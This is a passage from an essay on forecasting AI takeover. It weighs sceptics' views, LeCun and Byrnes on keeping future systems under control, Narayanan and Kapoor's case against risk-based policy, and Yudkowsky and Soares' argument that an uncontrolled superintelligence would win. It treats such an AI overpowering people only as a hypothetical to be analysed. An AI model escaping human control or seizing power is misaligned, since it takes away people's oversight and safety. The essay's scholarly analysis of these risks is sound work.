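The sceptics have a stronger case about the next few years, because a new design would need time to overtake the present one. If language models lack an essential ability, that is good evidence against a takeover in 2028 but much weaker evidence against one in 2045. One reader of *Foom & Doom 1* found this reassuring because he saw no reason to expect a much better design within five or ten years. Another replied that computing had recently become cheap enough for many more researchers to experiment. He estimated that a training run using roughly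 as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime cost about $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 in 2030. Even he thought such reasons alone justified no more than about a 25% chance of AGI within ten years.

Very low estimates require confidence about designs that don't exist yet. Someone who puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below one in a thousand has to believe that language models will almost certainly fail and that nothing else will succeed in time. The quick switch from game-playing programs to language models after 2016 makes it hard to defend a confident claim about every possible design over six years, though it doesn't show that AGI is close.

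LeCun does not make this mistake, because he expects another design to succeed. He and Byrnes both think language models will be superseded, but they reach nearly opposite conclusions about the danger. LeCun has argued that engineers could give future systems fixed objectives and safeguards that keep them under human control, while Byrnes thinks nobody yet knows how to do this safely. The failings of today's chatbots do little to settle their disagreement, which is about how likely a takeover would be given another design.

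People who worry about AI can make the sceptics' mistake too. Older science fiction is full of robots that reason perfectly but don't understand emotion, because the computers of the time were good at arithmetic and little else. The first popular chatbots could write a sympathetic letter but often got long multiplication wrong. A scenario writer who gives every future AI the habits of today's language models, whether frightening or reassuring, is likewise assuming that future machines will resemble current ones.

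### Whether such forecasts should guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to basing policy on these probabilities at all. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society because people and institutions had to change how they worked. They expect the same of AI, and think companies and governments will have many ways to control it besides giving it the right goals.

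Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in an earlier essay that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. An insurer can calculate the risk of a house fire from past fires, and an engineer can calculate a bridge's strength from a tested theory. Nobody has a record of past AI takeovers or a tested theory of them, so the estimates come down to personal judgement. Acting on them could also do harm. Governments that restricted advanced AI to a few companies, for example, would concentrate power and leave everyone else with fewer defences. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer measures that would help in many possible futures, such as reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and strengthening the institutions that AI might damage.

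The history of forecasting supports much of this. Kahn and Wiener were wrong about more than half of the innovations they called "very likely", and those forecasts were far less ambitious than a takeover scenario. The 1937 committee put the average time for an invention to become important at 50 years, which supports the point about slow adoption.

But some technologies moved much faster than that average, and the atomic bomb is the most important example. Vannevar Bush's advice to stop thinking about long-range nuclear rockets proved wrong within twelve years. A government that ignores every risk it can't measure is in effect guessing that those risks are zero. Narayanan and Kapoor are also making a forecast when they say AI will spread slowly and stay controllable. Their best argument is that the measures they recommend would still be useful if that forecast were wrong, but this is less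 convincing if a takeover could happen before those measures had time to work.

### Predicting the ending without the route

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an outcome can be easy to predict even when the steps leading to it are not. An ice cube in a glass of hot water will melt, though nobody can say where each molecule will go. A beginner playing a leading chess program can predict that he will lose, but not which moves the program will make. In their view, a superintelligence that nobody knew how to control would win in some way that people could not foresee, so errors in their story about Sable don't weaken their case.

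Several forecasts have succeeded in this way. Tsiolkovsky's equation applied to rockets whatever fuel they burned, and the cost of computing kept falling as one kind of machine replaced another. But those forecasters had a physical law or a measured trend. Physicists can predict the melting ice from thermodynamics, and the chess player knows the results of thousands of earlier games. Nobody has either kind of evidence about superintelligence. Marxists were also sure how capitalism would end without knowing what events would lead there, and Popper wrote his argument largely against that kind of confidence.

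The chess comparison also assumes that the program is trying to win. It supports the claim that people would lose a contest with a far more capable AI, but it can't show that there would be one. Whether there would be depends on the AI's goals, and the argument most needs evidence about those goals that doesn't come from a comparison.

*More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reports that Byrnes agrees with about 90% of the book and disputes some of its reasoning, but calls its conclusions overdetermined, meaning that several arguments lead to the same conclusion and it could survive if one of them failed. How much this helps depends on whether the arguments can fail separately. If three independent arguments each have a 30% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. But if all three rely on one premise that has a 40% chance of being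 true, and each has a separate 75% chance of being right when the premise is true, the chance that at least one is right is only 0.4 × (1 − 0.25³), or about 39%, even though each argument still has a 30% chance on its own. Arguments for an AI takeover often share a premise, such as that training will give AI goals that conflict with what people want.

### More worry, less worry or neither

Uncertainty about how future AI will work should make people at both extremes less confident, though it doesn't by itself make a takeover more or less likely. Suppose two people think there is a 65% chance that future AI will use the language-model design, and a 30% chance of takeover if it uses any other. One is 95% sure that language models would take over, and the other puts the chance at 0.1%. Accounting for other designs lowers the pessimist's overall estimate to about 72% and raises the optimist's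 to about 11%.

To go further, a forecaster needs a reason to think that unfamiliar designs would be safer or more dangerous than language models. One reason to expect more danger is that some safeguards, such as reading an AI's written reasoning, work only on known designs. But a new design might be easier to control or arrive late enough for people to prepare. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

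A possible permanent disaster may justify precautions even when its probability is low, because people stand to lose so much. That argument doesn't depend on how unpredictable AI is, but unpredictability does affect which precautions make sense. A test that works only on language models is less useful if another design has a 35% chance of replacing them, while a rule that two people must approve large payments is as useful with one design as with the other.
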